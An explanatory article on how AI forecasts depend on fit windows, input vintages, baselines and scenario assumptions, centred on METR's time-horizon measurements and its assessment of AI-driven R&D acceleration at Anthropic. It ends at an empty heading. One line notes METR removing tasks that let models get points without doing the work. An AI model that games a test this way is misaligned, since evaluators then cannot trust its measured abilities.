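# Base-Year and Scenario Choices in Forecasts of AI Capability and Impact

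## What a forecast fixes before it begins

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do at some future date and how they will affect the world. Forecasts of capability cover such things as the scores systems will reach on tests or the length of the tasks they will complete. Forecasts of impact cover economic growth, employment, electricity demand or harm. Economists, research institutes, AI companies and panels of forecasters all produce them, and their forecasts can differ by decades. Some of that difference reflects real disagreement about AI, and some comes from choices the forecasters made before they calculated anything, such as the year in which their data begin or the events they left out.

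To predict when an AI system will complete a task that takes a person a month, a forecaster needs a series of past measurements that shows a trend, a starting value for what the best system can do today, and a growth rule to carry that value forward. They also need a set of conditions under which they expect the rule to hold, such as a continued supply of chips, continued investment, and no government stopping the work. Changing any one of these choices can change the predicted date.

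A forecaster must also define the question precisely. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, counts a month as 167 working hours. It mainly counts a system as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. Anyone who wants a system reliable enough to work unsupervised would require a higher success rate and get a later forecast date. Even with these definitions, it is unclear what counts as a month-long task. One of the paper's main authors, writing later for METR, points out that its test tasks are all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people.

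### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues' data series tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

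METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. It set each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human timings. Each AI agent, a model plus software that lets it use tools, attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every run as a success or a failure.

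Success gets rarer as tasks get longer. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to that decline:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fit supplies β, which sets how steeply success falls with task length, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the agent has a 50% chance of success.

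The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve reaches p = 0.8. With natural logarithms, that length is h divided by 4^(1/β), so an agent with β = 1 has an 80% horizon one quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Both figures depend on the same two fitted numbers, so they are not independent measurements, as the METR note warns.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. That person is a newcomer, such as a freelancer or a new hire, who would take longer than a colleague already familiar with the project. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes,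 and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side.

The method assumes that the human time for each task is known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026) objects in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that this time may be based on few attempts and leaves out the failed ones. The method also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead fits a flexible curve, which allows difficulty to rise less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time.

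A suite of tasks also has a ceiling. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month of work is ten times as long. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

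### The rule of growth

With a horizon for each model, a forecaster can plot the values against the models' release dates and draw a line through them. METR's researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which amounts to assuming exponential growth:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is now the time since the start, and T is the doubling time, the time in which a quantity growing exponentially doubles. Suppose that the best system today has a horizon of one hour and that T is six months (a round number, not far from the seven months that Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025). Two years contain four doublings, so the horizon then is 16 hours. To find when it reaches a month, turn the formula round:

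t = T × log₂(167 / H₀) = 6 × 7.4 ≈ 44 months

The time needed to reach a target depends only logarithmically on the starting horizon, but it is proportional to the doubling time. If the true horizon today is two hours instead of one, the month-long task arrives one doubling, or six months, sooner. If the doubling time is eight months instead of six, it arrives about fifteen months later, and the gap widens for more distant targets. This is why the METR note gives more weight to the slope of the trend than to the horizon of any particular model.

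An exponential is still a choice, which METR defends by noting that it fit the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR's researchers also rejected a logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off, because they saw no slowdown in the data and because small differences in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings.

The main alternative to a constant doubling time is superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less than its predecessor, the system in the example reaches a one-month horizon after about 32 months instead of 44, and infinitely many doublings fit into five years (6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + ... = 60 months). One argument for something like this is that a system that could do whatever people can do, at any length, would have no finite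 horizon, so a trend that ends in such a system must bend upwards at some point. The argument doesn't establish when the bend comes or how sharp it is, and according to the METR note there is little data on either.

A trend can also change pace without changing its form. A breakpoint is a date at which the slope of a trend is estimated to have changed. To look for one, a forecaster fits two straight lines and estimates their slopes and the date when they meet.

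### Three meanings of "base year"

In statistics, the base year is the year whose index value is set to 100. In AI forecasting, the term can refer to three things. Confusing them causes problems because a forecast can be up to date in one respect and years old in another.

One choice a forecaster makes before beginning is the first date of the fit window, the span of dates whose data they use to estimate a trend. Kwa and colleagues start their fit window in 2019, with OpenAI's GPT-2.

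A forecast also fixes its input vintage, the date of the AI systems whose measured abilities it uses. If an economist writing in 2026 uses an experiment with a 2023 chatbot to estimate how much time AI saves office workers, the forecast has an input vintage of 2023.

The phrase can also mean the reference level, which is the fixed level or path from which the forecaster measures change. METR's reference level is the speed of the professionals it hired. Someone forecasting economic growth might use an imagined economy without AI.

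These choices affect different parts of the exponential rule. The fit window affects T. The input vintage affects H₀, because a forecaster who treats an old system as today's starts too low. The reference level determines what an hour of H means, since timing a slower group of people would make every task, and so every horizon, look longer.

### Measures beyond task length

Time horizons cover a narrow range of work. For a broader view, forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, that is, standard tests for AI systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test, and did so with a formula much like METR's:

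score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all these values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Benchmarks shared by several models connect the rest, which puts old and new models on the same scale.

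The scale is arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if you add ten to every C and every D, or if you double them all and halve every α. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, as on a thermometer, which serve as another reference level. It puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says it may revisit these points as new models and benchmarks come in. In a table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's earlier model o3 stands at about 147, a score that is meaningful only relative to others, such as GPT-5's, which is three points higher. Epoch AI estimated that, when the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. As long as that rough correspondence holds, a steady climb on the ECI would go with exponential growth in task length.

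Forecasts of economic impact need a different measure, total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If a firm makes 3% more with the same staff and machines, its TFP has risen by 3%. Hiring more people or buying more computers also raises output but does not by itself raise TFP, so economists use TFP to isolate what a technology adds. To estimate AI's contribution, they may start with exposed tasks, which are those they judge AI able to do or speed up substantially, and use the savings on those tasks to estimate the effect on the whole economy.

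### The conditions around the calculation

An omitted development is an event or process that would change a forecast's result but that the forecast does not represent. Whether the omission makes the forecast too high or too low depends on what was left out. Ho and colleagues name two developments that could upset their extrapolation of AI capabilities: growth in the computing power used for training might slow, and AI systems might begin to speed up AI research. The slowdown would make their forecast too high, and the speed-up would make it too low.

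The default scenario is the set of conditions that a forecaster assumes unless they state otherwise. A benign default might assume that no financial crash cuts off investment, no serious accident turns the public against AI, and no government orders a halt. Each of those events would probably slow development, so leaving them out tends to raise a capability forecast. It also tends to lower a forecast of harm, because an accident is itself a harm and people lose jobs and savings in a crash. But a halt might prevent more damage than it caused, in which case a forecaster who ignores it overstates harm. A benign default may also leave out good surprises, such as a better training method, and leaving those out lowers the capability forecast.

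How much the default scenario matters depends on the kind of claim the forecaster is making. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, best given with a date and a probability, such as a 60% chance that an AI system completes month-long software tasks by the end of 2029. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. For example, Kwa and colleagues wrote that, if their results generalise to real-world software tasks, the trend points to AI systems that within five years can automate many tasks that take people a month. If the results do not generalise, a missed date would not count against the prediction. A forecast with an unstated default scenario is also conditional, but readers cannot see the condition and may take the forecast as unconditional.

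A scenario describes one way events might unfold, and its author need not think it likely. Each added detail makes the scenario easier to picture but can only lower the chance that all of it comes true. In practice, scenarios are sometimes treated as forecasts. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a scenario of very rapid progress, yet Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, counts it among the forecasts that data can refute. Whether that is fair depends on how likely the AI Futures Project thought the scenario was.

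Forecasters have two common ways to handle conditions that no formula contains. They can ask people to weigh those conditions, including superforecasters, who have a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts. Or they can run a sensitivity analysis, changing the forecast's assumptions to see how much the result moves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to measurements, keeping the test results and refitting the time horizons with alternative statistical models.

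## How the dates chosen for a trend change the projection

Anyone who extends a trend has to decide which past dates to fit it to. If the trend is fitted to METR's measurements from 2024 onward rather than from 2019 onward, the projected date when AI first completes a month-long task is more than a year earlier.

### From a doubling time to an arrival date

For any quantity that grows exponentially, the wait for a target is the doubling time T multiplied by the number of doublings still to come:

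arrival time = T × log₂(target / current value)

If a measure rises linearly, as the ECI roughly does, the number of years until it reaches a threshold is the number of points remaining divided by the points gained per year, so the calculation needs no logarithm.

METR's chart puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, so the time horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach one month (log₂(13.9) = 3.8).

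In January 2026, METR published several estimates of the doubling time. It had just expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, with the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rising from 14 to 31. It then estimated the trend from three starting years and compared the results with those from the old suite. Each projected date in the table is February 2026 plus 3.8 times the doubling time.

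| Fit window starts in | Doubling time, new suite | Month-long task arrives | Doubling time, old suite | Month-long task arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | February 2028 | 195.8 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | June 2027 | 165.3 days | October 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | January 2027 | 108.9 days | March 2027 |

The 12-hour starting value includes a correction METR made to its statistical model in March 2026, but the January doubling times used for the slopes do not. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lower recent values flatten the trend, so applying the correction to the doubling times would probably lengthen them slightly.

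The starting value matters much less. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, and using it would make the projected date for the month-long task 24 days earlier with the shortest doubling time in the table and 54 days earlier with the longest. Each ten days added to the doubling time, T, makes the date 38 days later, so readers can use the table to work out the date for a newer doubling time. A doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues' November update, which uses longer tasks, should be used with a starting value from the same update.

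### The case for a long window and for a short one

A long window gives a misleading slope if the pace changed along the way. Suppose that horizons doubled every eight months for four years and then every four months for two years. A straight line fitted to all six years on a log scale has a doubling time of a little over six months, which describes neither period. The line also ends at about 40% of the true horizon on the last day. If the four-month pace continues, a forecaster who extends the trend from the end of that line, instead of from the latest measured model, will predict milestones too late because both the starting point and the growth rate are too low.

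METR's trend from 2019 has a second weakness. The three oldest models in it, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, cover the first four years, but METR did not run them on the new tasks because its current software for connecting models to tools would need large changes to work with them. Instead, METR made a "stitched" trend by joining their old scores to the new scores of later models. The points at the early end of the trend therefore stayed the same, which helps to explain why the doubling time from 2019 barely changed when METR changed the task suite.

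The results for the other two windows did change, because METR's estimates for individual models shifted on the new tasks. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for a November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. Growth between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 was 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The AI systems themselves had not changed, but the trend line from 2023 steepened enough to move the projected date for the month-long task by four months.

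Short windows are more exposed to this because each point has more influence on the slope. When n points lie evenly spaced over a span of L years, and each misses the true trend by a random amount of typical size s, the typical error of the fitted slope is about:

error of slope ≈ s × √12 / (L × √n)

Halving the window halves L, and it also halves n if models come out at a steady rate. The error then grows by a factor of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. A window a quarter as long has eight times the error.

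METR's data are thin. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, of which it counts 11 as state of the art, and a window from 2024 also drops the GPT-4 versions of 2023. Each point is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a gap of about two doublings. For the trend from 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which puts the month-long task between March and October 2027. It gives no interval for the trend from 2024. METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling tasks and runs, so they show how much the answer might change with other tasks but not with a different starting year.

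A forecaster can also pick a short window after seeing the data. Even when the true pace is constant, random scatter makes the slope steeper from some starting dates than from others. Someone who tries several dates and reports the steepest slope will find an acceleration that never happened, and someone who wants to show a slowdown can report the shallowest. Readers can't tell unless the forecaster also reports the rejected windows.

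Even an honest split by date can mislead when the series combines several companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plots the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on a logarithmic chart. The line looks nearly straight, but split by year, the same data show growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the part of 2026 for which he had data. He explains that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total's growth is the average of the two, weighted by revenue, so it rises towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company speeds up.

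The strongest reason to accept the noise of a short window is that the old pace may be over. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024 (doubling times of roughly 110 and 230 days). But it expects the faster pace to fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizeable part of spending on computing power. A company can multiply that spending many times over only while it is a small part of the budget. After that, it can grow little faster than the budget itself. On that view, a short window measures the present pace correctly but gives a poor forecast for a target several years away.

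Naam draws the opposite kind of conclusion from an even shorter window. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His data have the advantage of covering actual work, but four months is shorter than the doubling time METR has measured since 2023, and a single unusual month could account for much of the difference.

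For a target less than two years away, like the month-long task, the windows from 2023 and 2024 are the better guide, because the three old models that dominate the first part of the longer window have little bearing on near-term progress. In the table, these two windows give a range of about five months on the new suite, before allowing for noise in the slopes. For a target ten doublings away, the longer record deserves more weight, because relying on the recent pace means assuming that a rate observed for two years will last for two and a half more.

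### Acceleration as a ratio of two slopes

A claim that AI progress has accelerated compares two windows. The acceleration is the recent slope divided by the slope of an earlier reference period:

acceleration = recent slope / reference slope

A shorter doubling time means a steeper slope, so the slopes are compared by dividing the earlier window's doubling time by the recent one. In METR's figures, the trend since 2024 is 2.2 times as fast as the trend since 2019 (196.5 / 88.6) and 1.5 times as fast as the trend since 2023 (130.8 / 88.6). The two ratios differ only because the earlier windows start in different years.

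The arithmetic is the same for a capability index. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models now gain 28 points a year. They are improving 1.9 times as fast as in a reference period when they gained 15 points a year, but 1.4 times as fast as in one when they gained 20. Both figures can be correct, and the current rate is 28 points a year whichever period is chosen.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

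The most detailed measurement of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from the company's use of AI in its own research and development (R&D).

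According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, the information available to METR included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic had trained models over the years, and the company's computing power use, headcount, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, and its staff met frequently with two Anthropic researchers. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

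In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR handed over a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the removed material included estimates of acceleration in training, a breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and an analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

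Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to take a good deal on trust, as METR concedes.

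For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI, called the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes, describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable to scores on Epoch AI's index. To detect acceleration, the method fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

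METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this against everything else they had seen, METR's researchers judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

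The result depends partly on where the recent window ends and which models it includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its model Haiku 5.5, and that METR got a higher number by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them appear in the report as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. An outsider who could fit a trend only to the public models would have missed the steepest part of the curve.

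The estimate changes considerably under other reasonable analyses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. The low end of that range is well below the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers the uncertainty within one analysis but excludes the added uncertainty from the choice of analysis.

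One such choice is whether to allow for a one-time jump. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, but in one year an exceptionally large model adds another 5 points at once. The index gains 20 points that year, so anyone who measures the pace from that total will conclude that progress became 1.3 times as fast, even though the underlying pace never changed. Anthropic's data may include such a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a family of larger models than the Opus line.

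dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, used an AI model to redraw METR's published chart with a jump at that point. The slope after the jump came out at 1.63 times the earlier one. In another version the steeper slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, and the ratio was 1.69. These are informal fits to a handful of points. They do suggest that a jump explains some of the 1.9 and leaves most of the acceleration in place, and dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone can't account for the data.

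### Which earlier pace is the normal one

The reference period is harder to choose. METR says its estimate might be too high, partly because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If so, some of the acceleration measured by the ratio was the company's return to a normal pace over the past year.

Measurement error could also have made the earlier slope too low. The line between two models is flatter if the starting model's score is too high or the later model's score is too low. Scores for old models can change substantially when a tester revisits them. When METR revised its time horizons, for example, both GPT-4 scores fell by more than a third.

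On the other hand, METR also notes that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, so a single slope for the whole year may understate the current one. Automating more of the research could speed up growth again, and AECI growth had at times lagged behind growth in real-world impact. However, the index consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader work. That doubt concerns what the index measures, so it would remain with any reference period.

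*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, offers a rival account of the slow early pace in a comment written after METR's report. The best score across all developers on the public ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, a break that Epoch AI has also estimated. This break came mainly from OpenAI, whose new reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, overtook everyone else's. Anthropic's models showed a break of about the same size, but not until late 2025.

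nostalgebraist asks why this second break should not be the same technique paying off a year later at a different company. Few people credited AI assistance for the break of 2024, because the AI agents of that time were too weak to help much with research. And the frontier has not doubled its pace twice. Each of the two companies did so once, so anyone who multiplies the two ratios and concludes that AI now advances four times as fast as before 2024 is combining two different series.

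This account fits the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 rather well. Unlike a trend for Anthropic alone, a trend across all developers includes OpenAI's faster growth for most of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The pooled reference is therefore probably steeper, which makes the ratio smaller, as with the invented references of 20 and 15 points. Adding other developers may also lower the recent slope, so the steeper reference may not explain the whole gap.

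The 1.9 ratio is the relevant one for judging whether something changed inside Anthropic, since it holds the company constant. The 1.4 ratio is more useful for forecasting the most capable AI from any developer.

The distinction matters in practice when a company ties its safety measures to the pace of its own research. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

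### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The estimate rests on several kinds of evidence. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up, which removes one obvious alternative explanation. The staff it interviewed said that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them and has so far contributed little fully on its own. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight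 because employees put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. For example, a programmer who finishes the code in an hour may still wait a week for a training run.

Hiring is another possible cause. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

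The 80% also depends on the reference period. With the invented slopes of 28 points a year now and 15 in the reference period, the acceleration is 13 points. If AI accounts for 80% of that, or 10.4 points, Anthropic would be gaining 17.6 points a year without it. But if the company's normal pace is really 20 points, a return to normal accounts for 5 of the 13, and AI can account for at most 8, or 62%. If nostalgebraist is right that the whole break is a training technique arriving late, Anthropic would be gaining close to 28 points a year even without AI, and AI's share would be near zero.

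That last case is hard to reconcile with the interviews, and a single break in late 2025 doesn't explain why some growth rates rose again during 2026. It does fit METR's view that causes other than AI mattered most at the start. AI assistance probably explains much of the present pace. But the 80% figure is much less certain than the finding that the pace has risen, and most of the evidence that could settle it has been redacted.

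### Carrying an acceleration into a forecast

The reference period does not affect the projected arrival date. If models now gain 28 points a year and a target is 14 points away, the projected wait is six months, whether the forecaster describes the current pace as 1.9 times the pace of one period or 1.4 times the pace of another.

Errors arise when someone combines an acceleration ratio from one source with a slope from another. Dividing METR's doubling time since 2019 by 1.9 gives 103 days, which puts the month-long task about 13 months after Claude Opus 4.6. Dividing the doubling time since 2024 by 1.9 gives 47 days and a wait of about 6 months. Both calculations apply a speed-up measured in Anthropic's models to a trend across several developers, for which 1.4 is the closer figure. They also apply a ratio from a benchmark index to task lengths, which is safe only if the two measures speed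 up together. The first calculation has the further problem that its starting pace averages in the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3. METR got the 1.9 by dividing by the earlier growth rate of Anthropic's own scores on the AECI, so it can be multiplied only by that rate.

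## Tests and human baselines that stay fixed while AI improves

Capability forecasts estimate the rate of AI improvement from tests that stay the same while the systems improve. As systems approach the maximum score, their scores reflect less of their further improvement. The human results used for comparison also become outdated, because testers usually collect them only once.

### What happens near the top of a test

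Suppose that scores on a test follow the logistic formula behind the ECI and that models improve by the same amount each year. Starting from 50%, the score rises to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3% over five years, so the yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to about one. Researchers call such a test saturated. A forecaster who extends the raw scores will mistake the shrinking gains for slower improvement in the models and predict too little progress.

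The forecaster can run the formula backwards to recover the underlying ability, but small errors then have a large effect. On the recovered scale, going from 98% to 99% is as big a step as going from 50% to 67%. On a 100-task test, the first step takes one more solved task and the second takes 17, so a single faulty task can hide a large gain. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or that let a model easily get the points without doing the work.

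Equal steps on the recovered scale need not be equal steps in ability either, because the logistic formula only assumes that they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI works like the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of warming.

Time horizons have no maximum, since METR can always add longer tasks. But until it does, estimates of the longest horizons depend on very few tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in suite 1.1, the January 2026 version, take a person 16 hours or longer. If all five took exactly 16 hours and β were 1 in METR's curve, a model with a true horizon of 30 hours would have a 31% chance of solving exactly four. A model with a true horizon of 300 hours would still have a 21% chance, so that result would barely distinguish the two.

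The uncertainty grows fastest on the upper side because the suite has too few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range of nearly four doublings. Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original suite and 2.3 times with suite 1.1, which has more long tasks.

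The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler points out that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled than METR's other testers. If so, they would have finished sooner, making long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. Outsiders can't check this without more data from METR.

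Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over $1 million. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, had cost $100,000.

### METR's changes of suite

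For suite 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to its original suite of March 2025, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 26 got a new estimate of how long they take a human. The added tasks came from HCAST, a collection that had also supplied part of the original suite, and they had passed METR's quality checks after March 2025.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with either program. METR concluded that the new tasks and random noise explained most of the changes in its estimates, and the software a relatively small share.

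METR says progress since 2023 is 20% faster when measured on the new suite than on the old one. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, called the faster estimates the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI. But METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so a revision could slightly change what a horizon measures. Someone comparing the old and new figures could mistake this change in measurement for an acceleration.

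Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again in the update of 20 November 2026. They reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is between the suite 1.1 estimates for fit windows starting in 2023 and 2024, so it is not evidence that the pace has changed.

Some of the November tasks depend on judgment, and models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

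AI models are improving at this kind of work. METR describes designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to check.

A plausible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer automatically, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is poorly defined or slow to show. Test designers favour checkable tasks for the same practical reason, so a suite of such tasks measures AI where training has helped it most. An exponential trend on those tasks is therefore weak evidence about when AI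 will make good research decisions.

### Joining two versions of a series

When a suite changes, a forecaster who wants a long trend has to convert the old results to the new scale. Models measured on both versions make this possible. In the simplest case, every horizon changes by the same factor k:

new horizon = k × old horizon

Suppose model A scores 10 minutes on the old suite and 8 on the new one, and model B scores 60 and 48. The ratio k is 0.8 for both. An earlier model that scored 5 minutes on the old suite, and that nobody can run any more, is therefore given 4 minutes on the new scale. The doubling time stays the same because every point moves by the same factor.

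METR's change to suite 1.1 did not work like this. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, a factor of 0.65, while GPT-5 went from 138 to 214, a factor of 1.55. Suppose that an older model had a horizon of 30 seconds on the old suite. There are at least three defensible ways to convert it:

| Method | Converted horizon | Doubling time up to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two factors (geometric mean, almost exactly 1) | 30 seconds | 4.1 months |
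| Use the factor of the weaker model, GPT-4 | 19 seconds | 3.8 months |
| Draw a line through both models on a log scale and extend it | 10 seconds | 3.5 months |

The last column assumes that the older model came out three years before GPT-5. The choice of method alone changes the doubling time by about 15%, and further analysis of the two models can't show which method is right.

METR's stitched trend effectively sets the factor k to 1 for its three oldest models. If the factor is smaller for weaker models, those three points are too high and the long trend rises too slowly. But GPT-4's factor may be a poor guide to models with horizons of a few seconds. Both GPT-4 versions fall in the nearly flat part of Fithian's difficulty curve, where a small change in measured ability can correspond to a large change in task length. Their drop may therefore come from the shape of the curve rather than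 from a factor that applies to all weak models.

It is safer to join the two suites using several models from each end of the range. If their conversion factors agree, the forecaster can use a single factor for every model. If the factors change with ability, the forecaster can fit that change within the range that both suites cover, but has no basis for extending it beyond that range. In that case, it is better to fit the trend only to models measured on the new suite, even though the trend will be shorter.

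### Superforecasters' scores from 2024

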